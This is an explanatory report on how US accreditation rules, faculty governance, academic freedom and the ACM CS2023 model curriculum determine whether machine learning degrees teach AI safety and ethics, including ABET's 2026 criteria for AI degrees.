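# How accreditation and academic freedom shape whether machine learning degrees teach safety and ethics

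## Who decides what a machine learning degree contains

In the United States, professors, departments, university committees, governing boards, state governments and accreditors share the decision about what a machine learning degree contains, and no ministry writes the curriculum. Accreditors are private bodies that check whether a university or program meets a set standard. Whether graduates have learned how AI systems can harm people, or how to test one for dangerous failures, depends on what these parties require, allow or neglect. Accreditation can require a program to teach a subject, academic freedom protects a professor who wants to teach it, and university self-government protects a department that prefers to leave it out.

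Suppose a professor at a public university wants every machine learning student there to complete a two-week unit on finding and fixing failures in AI systems. Who must agree depends on which degree the students are taking, how many colleagues teach the course, and whether the unit would be compulsory.

### Safety content and ethics content

The professor's unit is about AI safety, which is easy to confuse with AI ethics. Ethics content covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI. For example, *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a short course at the University of Tokyo called "AI and Social Justice", in which students discuss cases from hiring, policing and health care and write a five- to ten-page paper.

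Safety content covers how AI systems fail or come to pursue goals nobody intended, and how to test for and reduce these problems. In a graduate course they taught in Japan, Tan and colleagues had teams of five or six students pick one failure, such as hallucination (confident but false output) or reward misspecification (training a system toward a target that does not capture what its designers wanted). Each team had to describe the risk, suggest probes or measurements that would reveal it, and propose one or two fixes.

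The exercise follows their definition of safety education, which is that students should learn to recognize common ways AI fails, plan simple evaluations that check for those failures, and propose practical remedies. A graduate with these three skills is safety-literate. The standard is modest because the course had no programming labs and was meant to build awareness and baseline competence. Someone who meets it could probably read a chatbot's test plan and notice a gap, but might well be unable to carry out the tests.

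Ethics and safety overlap. Bias in a hiring model is an ethics topic, yet Tan and colleagues count a bias audit as technical safety practice, and their end-of-course student questionnaire combined ethics and safety reasoning in a single item. The two can be told apart by what the student has to do. A student who argues over whether a hiring model treats applicants justly is doing ethics work, while one who designs a test of whether the model fails on applicants unlike those in its training data is doing safety work. The difference matters for accreditation because a department can satisfy an ethics requirement with a course in which students never test a model.

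### The degrees the unit would have to reach

Students have long learned machine learning through electives in a computer science bachelor's degree. Some universities group these electives into a named concentration, and some now offer AI as a separate major. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, searched the websites of 569 US institutions that together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. In April 2026 they found 118 AI concentrations, 89 minors and 73 majors, up from 62 majors at the end of January. More than half of the institutions had no AI program, though many of these still offer AI electives.

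Compulsory AI coursework varies widely among AI majors, from 3 to 42 of about 120 degree credits in the 66 majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues analyzed. At some universities, a professor could therefore reach every student in the major by adding a safety unit to one required AI course, while at others students take different electives and no single AI course would reach them all.

A master's degree adds a year or two of advanced courses. Muzny and colleagues, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, report particularly large increases in AI-related degrees at this level. A PhD consists mainly of supervised research, with few courses that everybody takes.

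Accreditation of individual programs covers some machine learning degrees but not others. ABET is the main US accreditor of engineering and computing programs. Its *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026) allows the Computing Accreditation Commission to review associate, bachelor's and master's programs, but not doctoral ones. In practice, the commission usually reviews bachelor's degrees in computer science. When such a degree is accredited, any machine learning concentration within it is covered too, because ABET requires every path through an accredited program to meet its criteria. A separate AI major is reviewed only if the university requests it.

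### From one professor to the governing board

A professor who teaches an elective alone can add a unit on safety or ethics next term. Under *The Freedom to Teach* (2013), a statement by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), faculty choose the materials, approach and assignments in courses for which they are individually responsible, and no chair, dean or other administrator can veto those choices. The AAUP is the main US organization that defends academic freedom. Its statements are not law, and a university can depart from them, but this one describes how most electives work.

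Adding a safety unit is harder in a required course with several sections, because the instructors share responsibility for the textbook and usually for the syllabus and examinations. The AAUP accepts that the group's decision may prevail over a dissenting member, so the professor has to persuade colleagues. If that fails, individual instructors may still assign extra material on subjects that they think the common textbook treats inadequately, but students in other sections would not get the safety unit.

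The faculty as a body decides whether a unit on safety or ethics is required for the degree. Under what US universities call shared governance, the board, administration and faculty divide authority according to their responsibilities. The classic text is the *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew up in 1966 with the American Council on Education and the Association of Governing Boards. It gives the faculty "primary responsibility" for curriculum and the power to set degree requirements. The faculty acts through department meetings, elected committees and a senate. A proposal typically goes from the department's curriculum committee to the college's and then to a university-wide body, and any of them can send it back.

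Muzny and colleagues estimate that approving a new AI degree takes one to two years. They suspect that concentrations are the most common AI program because departments can build them inside existing degrees with fewer hurdles. A department could probably add a two-week unit to an existing required course on its own. A new required course is more likely to meet resistance because it would push something else out of the degree.

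The president and the governing board rank above the faculty, and the board is nearly always the final authority within the institution. Under the 1966 statement, they should overrule the faculty on curriculum only in exceptional circumstances, and should explain why. A public university also answers to its state. The 1966 statement accepts that statutes may regulate such a university, but objects that outside requirements on course content impair its teaching. States can promote course content as well as block it. Muzny and colleagues list a 2026 New Jersey bill that would have the state's Secretary of Higher Education develop model AI curricula for public colleges.

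### Accreditors and professional societies

Institutional accreditation covers a whole university, while program accreditation covers part of one, usually a single degree. According to the U.S. Department of Education, institutional accreditation indicates that each part of a university contributes to its objectives, though not necessarily at the same level of quality. The department recognizes accrediting agencies but does not accredit universities or programs itself. A university needs approval from a recognized agency before its students can receive federal aid.

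Institutional accreditors get their power from student aid. They control access to more than $100 billion of it a year, according to *The good, the bad, and the vague* (2026), an analysis by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). But this power is a poor tool for changing a syllabus. An agency that judges an entire university has little reason to look inside a machine learning course, and it seems unlikely to threaten the university's student aid over a missing safety unit.

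Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the department issued a rule on October 29, 2026, that takes effect in July 2027. The rule will require accreditors to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and it will make it easier for new agencies to win recognition. Neither change puts AI safety into a curriculum, but the rule could shift power within universities. Mincy (2026), in *Proposed Federal Accreditation Rule Threatens Shared Governance*, objected to one provision of the draft. The provision's text only stops accreditors from second-guessing how a state appoints the board of a public college, but in the preamble the department described it as limiting accreditors to an advisory role on governance decisions that belong to states and boards. On that broad reading, an accreditor could do little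 to help faculty whose board had overruled them on the curriculum. The department reported no substantive changes between the draft and the final rule, so the ambiguity has probably survived.

Program accreditation is detailed enough that it could check for a safety unit, but it is voluntary. ABET reviews a program only at the written request of its institution, which must already hold institutional accreditation. Reviews come at least every six years. The program writes a self-study, and then a team visits for about three days to interview faculty and students, look at graded work and check that the curriculum covers the topics in the criteria. If an accredited program fails to satisfy a criterion, it normally gets about two years to fix the problem before it risks losing its accreditation.

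The professor would not need ABET's permission to add a unit on testing. A university must notify ABET of changes that could affect compliance, but the new unit would matter only if it displaced something the criteria require. ABET could make every computing program it accredits teach some safety content by adding it to the general criteria for computing degrees, whatever the local professors thought of the subject. Such a change would be slow, because ABET must open substantive revisions to public comment for at least 180 days.

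Professional societies' direct role is advisory. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), with the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, issues CS2023, the current model curriculum for bachelor's degrees in computer science. Departments can choose which parts to use, and Muzny and colleagues could find no documented case of a university applying the ACM guidelines to its whole curriculum. Societies also influence binding rules indirectly, because ABET's member societies help write its program criteria, the extra rules for degrees with particular names, and supply many of its reviewers. Such influence has become contentious across higher education. In *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, Blake (2026) found that policy experts largely agreed that trade groups have too much sway over certain accreditors, which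 costs students time and money.

### Academic freedom against autonomy

When an outsider tells them what to teach, professors appeal to academic freedom, which belongs to individual academics, and universities appeal to institutional autonomy. UNESCO's *Recommendation Concerning the Status of Higher Education Teaching Personnel* (1997) defines academic freedom as a right to teach, discuss, research and publish "without constriction by prescribed doctrine". Institutional autonomy means that a university has enough self-government to make its own decisions about academic work, standards and management. UNESCO treats this autonomy as a precondition of academic freedom. The AAUP has similarly called faculty governance "inextricably linked" with academic freedom.

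A professor and a university would be on the same side against a legislature that wanted to dictate a syllabus. They can come into conflict inside the university, because departments and committees exercise its autonomy and individual teachers are subject to their decisions. UNESCO's members anticipated this and specified that institutions should not use autonomy as a pretext for limiting teachers' rights. An article on the AAUP's website describes one such conflict. A department objected to how an instructor wanted to teach first-year composition, then agreed on condition that the instructor told nobody. The instructor taught the course as planned and never got to teach it again. The instructor, who wrote the article, remarks that the AAUP has surprisingly little advice on such conflicts.

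The department looks bad in that story, but a required safety unit would depend on the same power. Suppose the department votes that every section of its machine learning course must include the unit, and one professor considers the subject speculative and a waste of two weeks. Under the AAUP's standards, the group's decision may prevail, provided that everyone who teaches the course has had a proper say. The professor could reply with UNESCO's principle that nobody should have to teach against their best knowledge and conscience. Requiring safety content limits somebody's freedom in the classroom even when colleagues, rather than an accreditor, impose it.

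Autonomy may therefore get safety taught sooner, because one willing professor can start a course without waiting for a senate or a revision of ABET's criteria. Tan and colleagues built their course as an elective, and 35 students enrolled in 2024. But autonomy may also let whole departments leave the subject out for as long as nobody on the staff wants to teach it. Even where somebody does, most students may miss it, since they can choose other electives. If so, only a requirement, from the faculty or from outside, will reach the typical graduate.

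## What accreditation rules require

Every computing program that ABET accredits must show that its graduates can make judgments based on legal and ethical principles. ABET has no equivalent rule about AI safety, although its new criteria for AI degrees come closer to one than anything before them. How much an ethics or safety rule can change what programs teach depends on what a visiting team can check in three days and on what happens to a program that falls short.

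### How a review works

To get a review from ABET, a university sends a request, signed by its president or equivalent, by January 31 of the year it wants the visit. The degree must have produced at least one graduate in the two academic years before the visit, so a new AI major cannot be accredited when its first students enroll. A university with no previously accredited computing program must also pass a preliminary check of its documents.

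The program submits a self-study by July 1, explaining how it meets each criterion and describing every possible path to the degree. ABET then visits between September and December, normally from a Sunday to a Tuesday. It usually sends a team chair and one evaluator for each program. The evaluators come from a list kept by the subject's lead professional society, which in computing is CSAB. CSAB took on AI and machine learning degrees in October 2024.

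Besides the interviews and graded work, the evaluators consider recent graduates' transcripts and look for evidence that the program measures how well its students attain the required student outcomes. A student outcome is something graduates must be able to do, rather than a subject they must be taught.

The team presents its preliminary findings on the last day of its visit, and the university has seven days to correct factual errors. ABET later sends a draft statement, to which the university can respond within 30 days. In the statement, ABET classifies each shortcoming as a deficiency if the program does not satisfy a criterion, a weakness if it complies too weakly to protect its quality, or a concern if it complies now but might stop. If students in a machine learning concentration could graduate without the study of computing's effects on society that ABET requires, that would probably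 be a deficiency, because every path to the degree must meet the criteria. If all students studied the subject, but the only professor teaching it was close to retirement, the team might record a concern.

If a university corrects a shortcoming and documents the correction during the academic year of the review, ABET treats it as resolved. The commission votes the following July. A program with no remaining weakness or deficiency then waits six years for its next review, while one with a weakness must send a progress report or receive another visit after about two years. If an accredited program has a deficiency, ABET normally takes a "show cause" action, and the university has 60 days to tell students and faculty the reasons for the action and how it plans to fix the problem. ABET cannot take this action twice for the same deficiency, so a program that does not fix the problem will normally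 lose its accreditation. ABET can turn down a first-time applicant without taking this step.

Losing accreditation probably hurts a computing degree less than an engineering degree. Many engineering licensing bodies require a degree from an ABET-accredited program, but most programmers need no license. A university can also give up a degree's accreditation and keep offering the degree if it notifies ABET and the students. If ABET made its computing rules much more demanding, some departments would probably give up accreditation.

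Outsiders learn little about how strict the reviews are. ABET publishes whether a program is accredited, but it keeps its correspondence with universities confidential and forbids them to quote from it in public. If a law or university policy requires disclosure, the university must release the whole document. Nobody outside ABET can readily count how many programs it has faulted over ethics, and the text of the rules is better evidence of what ABET could enforce than of how it applies them in practice.

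### Topics without courses

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which covers the 2026–27 reviews, repeatedly states that the curriculum requirements "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses." A department can therefore teach a required ethics topic in a standalone course, in embedded ethics modules (short units inside technical courses), or in part of a lecture in a course on something else. The general criteria require at least 30 credit hours of computing topics but set no minimum for any single topic.

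ABET's rules leave professors most of the freedom they already had. ABET requires students to study certain subjects, but the faculty decide who teaches them, with which readings and for how long. The faculty must collectively have the breadth and depth to cover every part of the curriculum. A department could be criticized if nobody in it could teach a required topic competently, but ABET does not require an ethicist or any particular qualification in ethics.

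A program faces stricter requirements if the accreditation criteria list ethics as a student outcome than if they list it as a topic. The program needs evidence that it covered a topic, whereas for an outcome it must regularly collect evidence of what students can do, evaluate the results and use them to improve. The current layout of the criteria matches one that ABET (2016) proposed, in which the curriculum rules would set out content "without requiring assessment of the delivery of that content."

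### Ethics rules for every computing degree

ABET requires ethics both as a student outcome and as a curriculum topic. Under student outcome 4, graduates must understand their "professional responsibilities" and be able to make sound decisions in their work "based on legal and ethical principles." The curriculum must cover "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society." It must also cover security and privacy, which overlaps with ethics because privacy is a usual subject in ethics. Outcome 4 and the impacts topic also apply to two-year associate degrees.

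Neither rule is about AI. A student could meet outcome 4 by analyzing a case of software piracy, a data breach or a biased hiring model. Each program designs its own assessment. ABET lets it sample students' work and combine direct measures, such as graded assignments, with indirect ones, usually surveys. ABET sets no pass mark, so a department whose students write poor ethics essays can apparently still comply if it records the problem and changes its teaching.

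The general criteria have one possible place for safety content, outcome 2, which requires graduates to be able to design, implement and evaluate a computing-based solution that meets "a given set of computing requirements." If a project's requirements include behaving acceptably on unusual inputs, testing for failures is part of the outcome. But the program and its instructors choose the requirements, and they can limit them to speed and accuracy.

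ABET's rules for master's degrees are similar to those for bachelor's degrees but less strict in practice. Graduates of a stand-alone master's program must meet outcome 4, which is worded the same as for undergraduates. They must also have covered the impacts of computing, but earlier study or documented professional experience can count. A master's program in machine learning could therefore leave the topic out if its students had covered it as undergraduates. In an integrated program, which combines a bachelor's and a master's degree, ABET applies both rules to the bachelor's part. The master's part must have outcomes that prepare students for mastery of a specific field, but the rules for that part don't mention ethics separately.

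### Computer science, data science and engineering

The program criteria for computer science require at least 40 credit hours that include algorithms, programming languages, operating systems and other technical subjects, as well as mathematics and science. They add no ethics topic, so an accredited computer science degree only has to meet the ethics requirements in the general rules.

The rules do not require AI either. CSAB had proposed requiring "substantial coverage" of AI in computer science degrees, along with exposure to subjects such as human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. After reviewing public feedback, CSAB's board voted on February 1, 2025 not to advance any of the changes. A student can therefore earn an accredited computer science degree without studying machine learning or its failures. The same rules apply to a machine learning concentration unless the university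 asks ABET to review it as a separate program.

ABET has a more specific rule for data science programs. Their 45 credit hours must cover "data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness," and governance, which includes privacy, security and stewardship. ABET lists both among concepts that span the data science lifecycle, from acquiring data to deploying a model. This seems to mean that programs should connect ethics with their technical work rather than leave it to a single lecture at the end of the degree. The criteria also require programs to cover whether data are representative. This matters for safety because a model trained on unrepresentative data often fails on the people or situations that the data left out.

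Engineering students have to meet a broader ethics outcome than computing students. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires their judgments about ethical and professional responsibilities to consider the global, economic, environmental and societal effects of engineering solutions. Engineering programs must assess whether students can weigh these effects, whereas computing programs only have to teach them.

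Engineers must also be able to design solutions "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare." The word "safety" appears in this assessed outcome but in none of ABET's computing outcomes. An instructor could apply the outcome to a self-driving car's vision system, but a program can satisfy it entirely through the design of bridges and pumps. The engineering curriculum criterion does not list ethics as a separate subject area. ABET (2024) approved a clause on diversity, equity and inclusion for the 2025–26 criterion, but the clause no longer appears there.

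Which of the two sets of rules applies depends largely on the degree's title. ABET has assigned AI and machine learning degrees to its computing commission, while its engineering commission reviews degrees with "engineering" in the name. A degree in machine learning engineering might have to satisfy both sets, since ABET arranges a joint review when a title falls under more than one commission.

### The new criteria for AI degrees

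Until now an AI major could seek accreditation only under the general criteria, unless its title also brought it under another subject's criteria. On October 24, 2025, the Computing Area Delegation, which gives final approval to ABET's computing criteria, released draft program criteria for AI and machine learning degrees for comment. The computing commission approved a revised text in July 2026. Before the delegation's vote, CSAB (2026) expected it to give final approval on November 6, 2026, with the criteria taking effect in fall 2027. The delegation could instead send the proposal back for more work, so the July text is the last settled version but may not be the final one.

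That text, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), applies to computing degrees with "artificial intelligence," "machine learning" or a similar term in the title. Students must take at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, about a third of a typical bachelor's degree, and at least 9 of mathematics and statistics. The 42 hours must include advanced AI topics, at least one area in which people apply AI, and seven fundamental topics:

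- AI foundations, such as reasoning, heuristic search and knowledge representation
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
- machine learning, including deep learning
- design and implementation of AI solutions
- AI system architecture, infrastructure, workflows and MLOps (the practice of deploying and maintaining models)
- secure, ethical and responsible AI

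Several details changed between the draft and the July text.

| Part of the criteria | Draft, October 2025 | Text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional student outcome | Design and implement AI-based solutions | Design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions |
| Minimum coursework | 42 credit hours of AI | 42 credit hours of AI and computing |
| Seventh fundamental topic | Ethics and responsible AI | Secure, ethical, and responsible AI |
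| Topic on AI systems | Architecture and infrastructure | Architecture, infrastructure, AI/MLOps and workflows |
| Major project | Listed separately | Left to the general criteria, which already require one |

The new wording on coursework is more realistic for existing majors. Muzny and colleagues found that required AI coursework reached 42 credits only at the top of their range. The draft listed programming among its topics, so it was presumably meant to count ordinary programming courses too, but the July text makes that clear.

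The July text does not contain the words "safety", "robustness" or "alignment". The closest words to safety content are "evaluate" and "secure", both new since the draft. They may have come from the comments that ABET accepted until June 15, 2026.

The word "evaluate" probably changes little. Outcome 2 already requires every computing graduate to be able to evaluate a solution, so the revision mainly brings the AI outcome into line with it. ABET also does not distinguish between kinds of evaluation. A student could measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data or search for inputs that make a chatbot give dangerous advice, but only the second is the kind of testing that Tan and colleagues include in safety literacy.

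The word "secure" in ABET's criteria could lead to more teaching of AI safety. Security mostly concerns attackers, such as someone who steals a model, corrupts its training data or writes an input that makes it misbehave. Students who learn to test a model against such attacks are learning about robustness, which is part of AI safety. But safety also includes failures that involve no attacker, such as reward misspecification. A department could also interpret "secure" narrowly and teach only access control and encryption. ABET defines neither "secure" nor "responsible" AI in the criteria. A professor could fit a unit on AI failures under either word, and colleagues who thought the unit a waste of time could leave it out and still comply.

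ABET could have been more specific, as it is in cybersecurity. Graduates of those programs must be able to "maintain operations in the presence of risks and threats," and the required concepts include risk and adversarial thinking. An AI version might require graduates to be able to identify ways a system could fail and test for them. Programs still wouldn't have to offer a particular course, but they would have to assess whether students achieved this outcome.

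The new criteria will also not cover most students who learn machine learning in college. They apply only to AI majors, which are less common than AI concentrations inside other degrees, and colleges may never seek accreditation for many of them. Leaving a degree unaccredited is an easier way to avoid the rules than renaming it, which may not work because ABET also considers the curriculum, transcripts and publications when it decides which criteria apply.

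### The least a program could teach

An AI major whose faculty want accreditation but have little interest in ethics or safety could cover ABET's required material on secure, ethical and responsible AI in two sessions of a required machine learning course. In one, students would discuss a hiring model that disadvantages women. In the other, they would learn how an attacker could tamper with training data. The first session would also cover the general topic on the impacts of computing, because ABET requires a program to satisfy overlapping requirements only once. An ordinary systems course would cover the general topic of security and privacy.

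For outcome 4, every student writes a two-page analysis of the hiring case. Every few years, a committee scores a sample of 20 papers using a short guide. The committee finds that students cite discrimination law but say little about ethical principles, so it adds a reading and records the change in the minutes. For the AI-specific outcome, students build an image classifier in their final project and report its accuracy.

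A program whose entire ethics component is two class sessions and one short paper appears to satisfy the text of the July 2026 criteria. A strict evaluator might still call this a weakness and cite ABET's demand for "up-to-date coverage," but could not cite a required number of hours. The program's graduates could discuss a biased hiring model and would have seen one way to attack an AI system. They would not be safety-literate, because they would never have planned a test for anything except accuracy.

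An accredited computer science degree with a machine learning concentration could even omit the session on training data, since the computer science criteria have no AI topic. The paper and the remaining session could both be about another part of computing, such as software licensing or social media. Students would then specialize in machine learning without any compulsory AI ethics or AI safety content.

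ABET describes its criteria as minimum standards. They are flexible enough for a department to require a full course on testing AI systems and present it as evidence for the seventh topic and the AI outcome. A professor who wants every student to take a two-week safety unit could tell the curriculum committee that the unit would help with the next accreditation review. That argument is useful, but it is much weaker once a colleague points out that two sessions would be enough. Audits of course catalogs could show whether accredited programs teach more ethics than others.

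### Proposals for all computing degrees

In July 2026 the computing commission also approved proposals that would apply well beyond AI majors. CSAB (2026) expects final action at ABET's governance meeting in fall 2027, after a year of public comment that depended on the delegation's approval on November 6.

One proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the first required topic in the general criteria, which covers the techniques, skills and tools needed for computing work. Every accredited bachelor's degree in computing would have to cover it, including computer science degrees that require no AI course. Its place in a list of techniques and tools suggests that ABET mainly has in mind students who use AI for other work, such as programmers who must check code that a model wrote. Checking a model's output teaches students something about how AI fails, but not how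 to build a safer system. A department could probably meet the rule with a lesson on disclosing AI use and checking for errors.

The proposal also has to fit with ABET's stated respect for university autonomy. In its statement on AI, ABET says it will not prescribe whether or how universities use AI to support learning, but it reserves its commissions' right to add AI topics to the criteria. A professor could therefore still ban chatbots from an algorithms course, as long as students learned about responsible use elsewhere in the degree.

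Another proposal would define "professional responsibilities," the phrase at the start of outcome 4, as what people who work in computing owe to individuals, organizations, society and the environment, according to "established codes of professional ethics and conduct." This would give instructors something concrete to assess. An assignment that dealt only with workplace etiquette would be harder to defend, and a reviewer could ask which code the students had studied. Programs might reduce ethics to knowledge of a code, since recall is easier to grade than judgment. But the other half of outcome 4 would still require students to make judgments, so a program that tested only recall would not meet it.

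A proposed change to ABET's faculty criterion could help protect the faculty's authority over the curriculum. The faculty currently must have enough responsibility and authority to improve the program. Under the new wording, they would collectively need the "breadth, depth, responsibility, and authority" to develop, cover, update and assess all areas of the curriculum, and the people mainly responsible for it would need relevant qualifications or experience. If a governing board or legislature took control of a required topic away from the faculty, the faculty could argue that the program no longer met the criterion. The new wording could also count against a department with nobody able to teach responsible AI.

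For master's degrees, the commission proposes merging the separate rules for stand-alone and integrated programs. CSAB's text keeps outcome 4 unchanged and still allows students to have met the impacts topic in earlier study. With one list of outcomes for all master's programs, integrated degrees would apparently have to meet the ethics outcome at master's level too. CSAB also expects a final decision on this in fall 2027, along with one on the proposed changes to the computer science criteria. Those changes replace terms such as "substantial coverage" and "exposure to," and again add neither ethics nor AI.

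None of the proposals mentions AI safety, but the comment period is an unusually good opportunity to add it to the general criteria, because ABET can adopt a substantive change that results from comments without opening a new comment period. A commenter could ask, for example, that "responsible use" include recognizing and testing for common AI failures. If the commission and the delegation agreed, the addition could pass with the rest of the proposal in fall 2027. A new proposal released for comment that fall would take effect in 2029 if it followed the timetable of the AI criteria, which were planned to start about two years after the draft was released.

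### Programs outside the United States

ABET also accredits degrees outside the United States under the same criteria, so a machine learning degree there that seeks accreditation must assess outcome 4 and, once the AI criteria apply, cover secure, ethical and responsible AI. The university must have the right to grant degrees in its own country, and each relevant national authority or accreditor must acknowledge the request for review. The program writes its self-study in English, even if it teaches in another language.

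Accreditors in other countries can cooperate with ABET without adopting its criteria. ABET has signed several mutual recognition agreements, under which accreditors accept each other's accredited programs as substantially equivalent. The signatories recommend that graduates of these programs be treated as academically prepared for entry-level practice in each other's countries, and they review one another periodically. Equivalent programs don't need identical curricula, so one could require a course on AI failures while another had only two class sessions on ethics.

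## What the professional curriculum guidelines recommend

ABET sets no minimum number of hours for ethics and does not require computer science students to study AI. CS2023, the model curriculum, recommends 270 class hours for every student, including 18 on society, ethics and the profession and 12 on AI. Departments do not have to follow it, though, and it contains very little AI safety.

### How CS2023 works

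ACM published its first model curriculum in 1968 and now revises it about once a decade. A task force of 94 people from 17 countries wrote the latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took part for the first time. The task force's 17 committees, one for each subject, released three drafts for comment between May 2022 and August 2023 and finished in January 2024. Outsiders had less influence than the three drafts suggest, because only two completed a formal review of the AI material and three of the ethics material, though others sent informal comments.

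The 17 subjects are called knowledge areas. One is AI, another is security, and the ethics area is called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. Each area consists of knowledge units, which list topics and sample learning outcomes. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* sorts the topics into three groups:

- CS Core topics are ones that every computer science graduate must know.
- KA Core topics ("KA" is short for knowledge area) are for programs that choose to cover an area in depth.
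- Non-core topics are optional.

Core hours are the committees' estimates of how much class time the core topics need. A course has about 40 hours, so the 270 CS Core hours fill nearly seven courses. A department is then supposed to pick a few knowledge areas to emphasize and teach many of their KA Core topics. It can teach a knowledge area as one course or divide it among several.

### Hours in 2013 and 2023

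The 2013 edition, CS2013, divided core topics into two tiers. Programs were supposed to cover all of the first tier and at least 80% of the second.

| Knowledge area | 2013, first tier | 2013, second tier | 2023, CS Core | 2023, KA Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, Ethics, and the Profession | 11 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| All areas | 165 | 143 | 270 | not additive |

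AI gained more than ethics or security did when CS2023 is compared with the first tier of the 2013 guidelines. AI had no hours in that tier, and a program could apparently have skipped all ten second-tier AI hours and still covered 80% of the second tier. In CS2023, AI accounts for 4.4% of the hours meant for all students.

Ethics has 18 hours in the 2023 CS Core, only two more than in the 2001 edition or in both tiers of the 2013 edition combined. Those 18 hours are 6.7% of the CS Core, the same share that its 11 first-tier hours made up of the first tier in 2013. The 2001 edition also covered safety within ethics. Swarthmore College's *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues*, a copy of that edition's ethics section, includes a two-hour core unit on the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems. The 2023 ethics area has no such unit, although software engineering has one on reliability.

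### The AI area

The AI area has twelve units, and five of them have core hours.

| Unit | CS Core hours | KA Core hours | Closest to safety, for every student | Closest to safety, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | 1 | Brief overview of AI's effects | More depth, including security |
| Search | 2 | 6 | None | None |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 | 2 | None | None |
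| Machine learning | 4 | 6 | Testing on held-out data, a model's pitfalls, bias | More performance measures, explainability |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | 3 | Shortcomings of generative models, human oversight | The same in more depth |
| Seven others, including agents and robotics | 0 | 0 | None | Oversight of robots, autonomous weapons |

The guidelines recommend that every student learn to keep training data separate from test data, measure a classifier's performance on examples it has not seen, and understand where a model falls short. Students should also hear about bias and "unintended consequences," and get an overview of language models and their pitfalls. One sample learning outcome is to describe how current generative models fail and how those failures could affect the models' use in an application.

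That outcome comes closest in the AI area to Tan and colleagues' definition of safety literacy, but it covers only one of their three skills, recognizing failures. Its verb, "describe," also belongs to the lowest of the four skill levels in CS2023. The sample outcome on ethics is more demanding, since students must analyze the societal impact of a real application. Students do learn to evaluate models, but mainly by the accuracy of their predictions.

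The AI area has no topic on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Its topics also don't mention reward misspecification or robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. The optional topics include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behavior. This is relevant to alignment, but it has no assigned hours and appears in a long list of advanced methods.

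The committee's public logs of its replies to comments suggest how safety came to be missing. In ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023), the log for the third draft, one commenter asked for a bit more emphasis on ethics. The committee agreed and raised the unit on applications and societal impact from two hours to three, but the extra hour also had to cover new material on generative models. Another commenter noticed that none of the machine learning outcomes mentioned ethics, and the committee added one that did.

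In ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023), the committee declined two requests to expand the coverage of ethics in AI. One reviewer of the second draft proposed cutting search to make room for units on ethical AI. The committee replied that search needed its hours and that the societal impact unit already included ethics. Another reviewer wanted the draft to list the major ethical issues for each field in which people use AI. The committee preferred to let instructors identify the issues in whatever applications they chose.

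The comment that came closest to proposing a safety topic was on the first draft. ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023) records that a reviewer suggested adding collaboration to the introductory unit and cited a paper on open problems in cooperative AI. The committee left collaboration to other units but accepted a request to add inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody in the three logs asked for alignment, robustness or tests for dangerous behavior. The logs cover only the major comments, but safety seems to be missing because hardly anybody proposed it.

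Someone could propose a change now, because ACM is collecting suggestions for the next edition of its guidelines. It has accepted for consideration a suggestion that AI get more core hours. At the usual pace, the next edition would appear in the early 2030s. Until then, a professor who wants a two-week safety unit can point out that the CS2023 task force expected the AI area to age quickly and called it "imperative" that faculty consider teaching recent advances. Finding time would be difficult, because two weeks of a 40-hour course is five or six hours, about half of what CS2023 sets aside for AI.

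### The ethics and security areas

The ethics area has eleven units. ACM's *SEP CS Core* lists topics for every student in nine of them. It appears to be an earlier draft, so the final wording may differ:

- **Social context:** the effects of AI and social media on people and politics, and the use of facial recognition and policing software
- **Ethical analysis:** ethical theories, fallacies in argument and the influence of culture
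- **Professional ethics:** codes of conduct, liability, and how to report systems that may break the law
- **Intellectual property:** its philosophical and legal foundations
- **Privacy and civil liberties:** mass data collection and technical ways to protect privacy
- **Communication:** documentation, teamwork and writing for different audiences
- **Sustainability:** environmental and social costs, including electronic waste
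- **Security policies, laws and computer crimes:** hacking, fraud and malware
- **Diversity, equity and inclusion:** who builds technology and whom it serves

The other two units, on the history and the economics of computing, have no topics for every student in this list.

Of the 18 hours, only the unit on social context is mainly about AI, and a good part of the time goes to subjects such as copyright and technical writing. The word "safety" appears once, in the unit on professional ethics, as an example of what software professionals are accountable for. Students could learn from that unit who is responsible when a system fails, but not how to find the failure beforehand.

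The security area has better safety content, though most of it is optional. Every student should learn how AI helps attackers and defenders, and how to create a threat model, which is an account of who might attack a system and how. That skill would transfer well to AI. The KA Core adds a topic on trust in machine learning systems, which includes verified training data, repeatable evaluation tests and independent certification. It also covers misuse, with deepfakes as the example, and one of its learning outcomes is to "evaluate and predict emergent behavior" in AI and related fields. But a program that emphasizes AI need not emphasize security, so the students who build models may never see the KA Core material.

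### Why the task force spread ethics around

Amruth Kumar, a professor at Ramapo College and one of the task force's two co-chairs, wants students to encounter ethics in every course they take. In Hurley's *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science*, an interview for the trade publication IT Brew, Kumar calls the 2013 approach a silo. In his view, a database course should cover data privacy, and a graphics course should cover credit for the people who made the original images.

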